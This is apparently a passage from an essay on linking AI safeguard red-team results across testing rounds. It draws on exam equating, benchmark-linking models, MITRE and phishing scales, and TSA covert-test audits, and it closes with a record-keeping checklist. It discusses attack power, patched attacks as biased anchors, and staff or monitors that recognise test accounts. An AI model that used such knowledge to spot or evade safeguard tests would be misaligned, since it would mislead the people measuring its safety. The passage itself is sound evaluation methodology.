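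Rescoring old transcripts is usually the cheapest way to link two rounds of testing, and it shows how much of a change came from the judge. Suppose the old judge reported a success rate of 40% in the first round, and a new judge reports 25% in the second. When the new judge scores the first round's transcripts, it reports 28%. Of the 15-point fall, 12 points came from the change of judge and three from everything else. If the old judge is still available, it should also score the second round's transcripts, because the gap between the judges may differ between the two systems. Using human labels to estimate and correct for each judge's errors would be better still.

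### Linking two exams

Exam boards face a similar problem every year, because if the average mark rises, the candidates may be better or the questions may be easier. *Linking* puts the results of two tests on one scale. *Equating* is a strict form of linking for tests so similar that their scores are interchangeable. A board can link two exams by reusing some questions or by having some candidates take both.

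In a safeguard test, attacks can play the part of questions, and a system passes a question by withstanding the attack. Suppose two rounds each run many attacks on several systems and estimate the power of every attack in log-odds. Each round sets its own zero, so a power of 1 in one round may not mean the same as a power of 1 in the other. Three attacks appear in both rounds:

| Attack | Power in round 1 | Power in round 2 | Difference |
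|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the attacks themselves haven't changed, the second round's zero must be 1.0 higher than the first round's. Adding 1.0 to every second-round result puts it on the first round's scale, so a safeguard with a strength of 1.2 in the second round has a strength of 2.2 on that scale.

### Why a patched attack is a bad anchor

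Linking depends on a shared question being equally difficult in both periods. If an exam question leaks, candidates can memorise the answer and get it right without knowing the subject. Similarly, a system patched against one attack can withstand that attack without having become any stronger against others.

Suppose the developers in the second round have all patched their safeguards against attack C, which reduces its power by 2. Its measured power is then −1.5 instead of 0.5. The three differences become 1.0, 1.0 and 3.0, and their average is 1.67. Adding 1.67 to the second round's results makes every second-round safeguard look 0.67 stronger than it is. Here the team would notice that C disagrees with A and B, drop it, and get the right answer from the other two.

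But checking the anchors against one another can't reveal an error that affects all of them equally, and developers often patch against every attack in a public set. If they weaken A, B and C by 2 each, all three differences are 3.0. The anchors agree, but the safeguard's strength comes out as 4.2 instead of 2.2.

Attacks that developers have never seen make better anchors for comparison. So do old safeguards that have been left unchanged, since attacks on a saved classifier don't change it. An old safeguard may still become easier to break as people publish attacks on it, which would make newer safeguards look stronger than they are. Organisers can reduce this problem by keeping the old safeguard private or by counting successes from published attacks separately.

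### Joining benchmarks through shared models

AI researchers have already used shared systems to link capability tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks, most of which had tested only some of the same models. They gave each model one capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

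where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how spread out the tasks are in difficulty. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most tasks to passing most of them.

A chain of shared models can connect two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose all slopes are 1. On an old benchmark, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 73%, so Y is 1 unit more capable. On a newer, harder benchmark, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, so Z is 1 unit more capable than Y and 2 units more than X.

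The data don't determine the zero point of this scale or the size of its units. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

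The formula predicted scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But some models didn't fit a single scale. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

A similar scale for safeguards would use strength in place of capability and test rounds in place of benchmarks. It would be harder to build. A released model's weights don't change, so an old score still describes the model, but a developer can patch a safeguard every day without changing the product's name. Each version of the safeguard would have to count as a separate system, and many versions would appear in only one round, so they couldn't help link that round to others.

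Very strong safeguards would also be hard to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them and the curve is flat there. A round with no successful attacks has the same problem. Their fitting method penalises extreme values, so it would still assign the safeguard a finite strength, but that number would depend heavily on the size of the penalty.

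A combined scale also depends on which tests it includes. Because Ho and colleagues used each benchmark's average score rather than its individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Gray Swan's tracker alone has 17 benchmarks, so a scale that counted each of them equally could mostly reflect one company's methods. A single strength score for each model would also hide differences like those in Cisco's study, where the models ranked differently on single messages than in longer conversations.

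A bend in a linked trend is weak evidence that progress has sped up. When Ho and colleagues simulated data with no acceleration, their detection method found one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise in the data and the length of the observation period. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

### A new adversary every round

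Cybersecurity test results are also hard to compare over time. In ATT&CK Evaluations, the US non-profit MITRE tests whether commercial security products detect an intrusion. Its testers imitate known hacking groups, such as APT3 in the first round and APT29 in the second. MITRE has also revised its scoring from round to round.

Products in the same round face the same attack, so a buyer can compare them. But a product that detects 90% of the steps in one round and 80% in the next may not have become worse. The second group's methods may be harder to detect, or the new rules may no longer count some kinds of alert as a detection. Changing the adversary keeps the test close to current threats but leaves no fixed reference for measuring a trend. To measure a product's progress, a vendor could run the earlier attack on the current version and the current attack on the earlier version. Both runs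 would need the same scoring rules.

### Phishing emails and their difficulty

Many organisations send their own employees fake phishing emails and count how many people click on the link. Security chiefs worry when click rates are high or erratic, because they have to defend their training budgets. Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) argue in *A Phish Scale* that click rates should vary, since some emails are harder to recognise than others. NIST points out that a low rate can also give a false sense of security, because the email may have been too easy to recognise or too similar to one from an earlier exercise.

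The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to rate how hard a phishing email is to recognise. The rater first counts the cues that might give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, a disguised link or a threat. The guide lists 23 kinds of cue, and the rater counts every occurrence of each. Up to eight cues is classed as "few", nine to 14 as "some", and 15 or more as "many". Emails with fewer cues are harder to recognise.

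The rater then judges how well the email's story fits the people who receive it. Four elements each get 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points:

- whether the email imitates a normal process at work
- whether it is relevant to the recipients' jobs
- whether it fits current events
- whether recipients would worry about the consequences of not clicking

A fifth element, also worth up to 8 points, covers training or warnings the recipients have had, and the rater subtracts its score from the total. A result of 18 or more is a strong fit, 11 to 17 is medium and 10 or less is weak. A table combines the fit with the number of cues to give the final rating.

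Suppose an email with ten cues gets 6, 6, 4 and 4 points on the first four elements. The staff have had little training, so the rater subtracts 2, which leaves 18. The fit is strong and the email is "very difficult". The organisation then warns everyone about this kind of email, so the rater subtracts 8 instead of 2. The text of the email is the same, but the total is now 12, which makes the fit medium and the email only "moderately difficult".

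A patched attack likewise becomes easier for a safeguard to stop while its wording stays the same. This creates a problem for measuring progress with the scale. If clicks on the email fall from 20% to 10% after the warning, the new rating makes the second test look easier. But the staff recognise the email better because of the warning, so adjusting for the new rating would remove part of the improvement the organisation wanted to measure.

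The guide avoids this mistake by offering the rating as context instead of calculating an adjusted click rate. For example, high click rates on a very difficult email are understandable, while high rates on an easy one suggest that staff need different training. Red teams could rate their attacks similarly, using written criteria such as how many steps an attack takes and whether it was already public. To follow a safeguard over time, they should keep an attack's original rating even after the developer has patched the safeguard against it.

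### What went wrong with US airport tests

TSA's covert tests are a closer parallel to red-teaming, because testers pose as passengers and try to smuggle simulated bombs and other threat items past screeners. The main public evidence about the quality of these tests comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In 2015 a contractor repeated the tests that TSA staff at local airports had been running, and screeners did worse. TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably made the screeners look better than they were, partly because local airports had trouble keeping the tests secret. GAO also found that some airports had failed to report required test results over fiscal years 2009 to 2014.

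TSA then began checking the local tests regularly. Local teams kept testing their own airports, and teams sent from headquarters ran some of the same scenarios. TSA expected the two sets of detection rates to be similar nationwide, so a large gap would point to a problem with the local tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018.

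For checked baggage, the gap between the two teams' detection rates stayed within TSA's limit. At passenger checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower rates in all three half-year periods, and the gap exceeded the limit. The rates are classified. Since both teams tested the same workforce with the same scenarios, the difference probably came mainly from how they carried out the tests.

The auditors saw several likely reasons when they watched local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests, which could have alerted the screeners. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the airport used the same bag every time. About 80 local teams also built their own threat items, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some items may have been easier to detect than others.

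A trend in the local results could therefore have pointed in the wrong direction. If an airport had bought a new test bag and kept its coordinator out of sight, its detection rate would have fallen even if the screeners were as good as before. The headquarters tests provided a fixed point of comparison that could reveal this error. An AI developer that always tests from the same accounts may have the same problem if its staff or monitoring system can recognise those accounts.

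The audit also found that testers struggled to explain failures. They had to attribute each one to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill or not taking the procedure seriously enough. Headquarters testers told the auditors that they chose one of these causes by default after ruling out the others. A full account of each failure would have been more useful, because a later team could have reclassified the failures under clearer definitions.

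A second TSA office, Inspection, had done better since redesigning its tests in 2016. Its specialists built every threat item and hid it in the same way each time. The office chose airports at random, and testers couldn't return to one within a set period. They tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, before word could spread. The office also decided before testing which data it would exclude, so that nobody could drop inconvenient results later. It required a confidence interval for every detection rate.

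According to the follow-up notes on GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA reviewed its programme and decided that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough for national analysis. TSA stopped using the headquarters tests as a check in December 2018. In March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, which tracks detection rates for certain threat items over time at a selection of airports.

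TSA's *Report Encourages Process Improvements, Validates Testing Methodology* (2008) described the agency's earlier covert tests as a way to find and close vulnerabilities, and "not a test of how good our officers are". A team with that aim should change its methods whenever it has a better idea, but measuring a trend requires keeping some methods fixed. An AI developer that wants to do both could reserve part of each round's budget for anchors, the methods that stay fixed, and let the testers use the rest as they like.

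### The minimum record

A later team can use an anchor only if the earlier team kept it. In an audit of tests from 2002 to 2007, GAO advised TSA to document the causes of test failures. Safeguard testers need to record causes too, along with technical details that airport testers don't have to consider.

The UK AI Security Institute reports that raising the limit on AI agents' computing power changes both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. An automated red team with more computing power could likewise make a safeguard look weaker than it did the year before.

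Where an attack was developed also matters. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another system. If one round uses direct attacks and the next uses transfer attacks, the success rate may fall because the attackers had less chance to practise on the target.

| What to keep | What a later team can do with it |
|---|---|
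| The claim, the threat model, the dates, and any rules for excluding data, written before the round | Check that both rounds asked the same question |
| The exact model and classifier versions, thresholds, system prompt and sampling settings, with a saved copy where possible | Attack the old safeguard with new testers |
| Every request and the marking scheme | Reuse the requests and apply the same standard |
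| Each tester's skills, earlier rounds, pay and AI assistants, under a code name | Recruit similar testers and allow for practice |
| Full transcripts of successes and failures, including the origin of each attack and whether it was already public | Rerun the attacks and score the answers again |
| Hours, inputs, money and computing power for each tester, and the reason each one stopped | Compare effort, including searches that found nothing |
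| The judge's version, instructions and individual scores, with a sample of human labels | Separate a change of judge from a change in the safeguard |
| The result of every attempt, and the rule for combining attempts | Recalculate the success rate under a different rule |
| The harmless requests used to measure false alarms, and the classifier's score for each | Compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate |
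| Results for every anchor used in the round | Link the round to earlier and later ones |
| A dated list of patches and of the attacks behind them | Exclude patched attacks from the anchors |

Much of the material from a red-team test is too dangerous or too private to publish. The developer can release the settings, the counting rules and the totals, and keep the transcripts and the saved system in encrypted storage. An outside body such as a government institute should hold a second copy, because the developer may later retire the model or have little interest in helping someone test it again.

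A small team that can't keep the whole record should give priority to the safeguard itself and the full transcripts. With the transcripts, it can recalculate a success rate or use a new judge years later. It can run new attacks on the old safeguard only if it saved a working copy.
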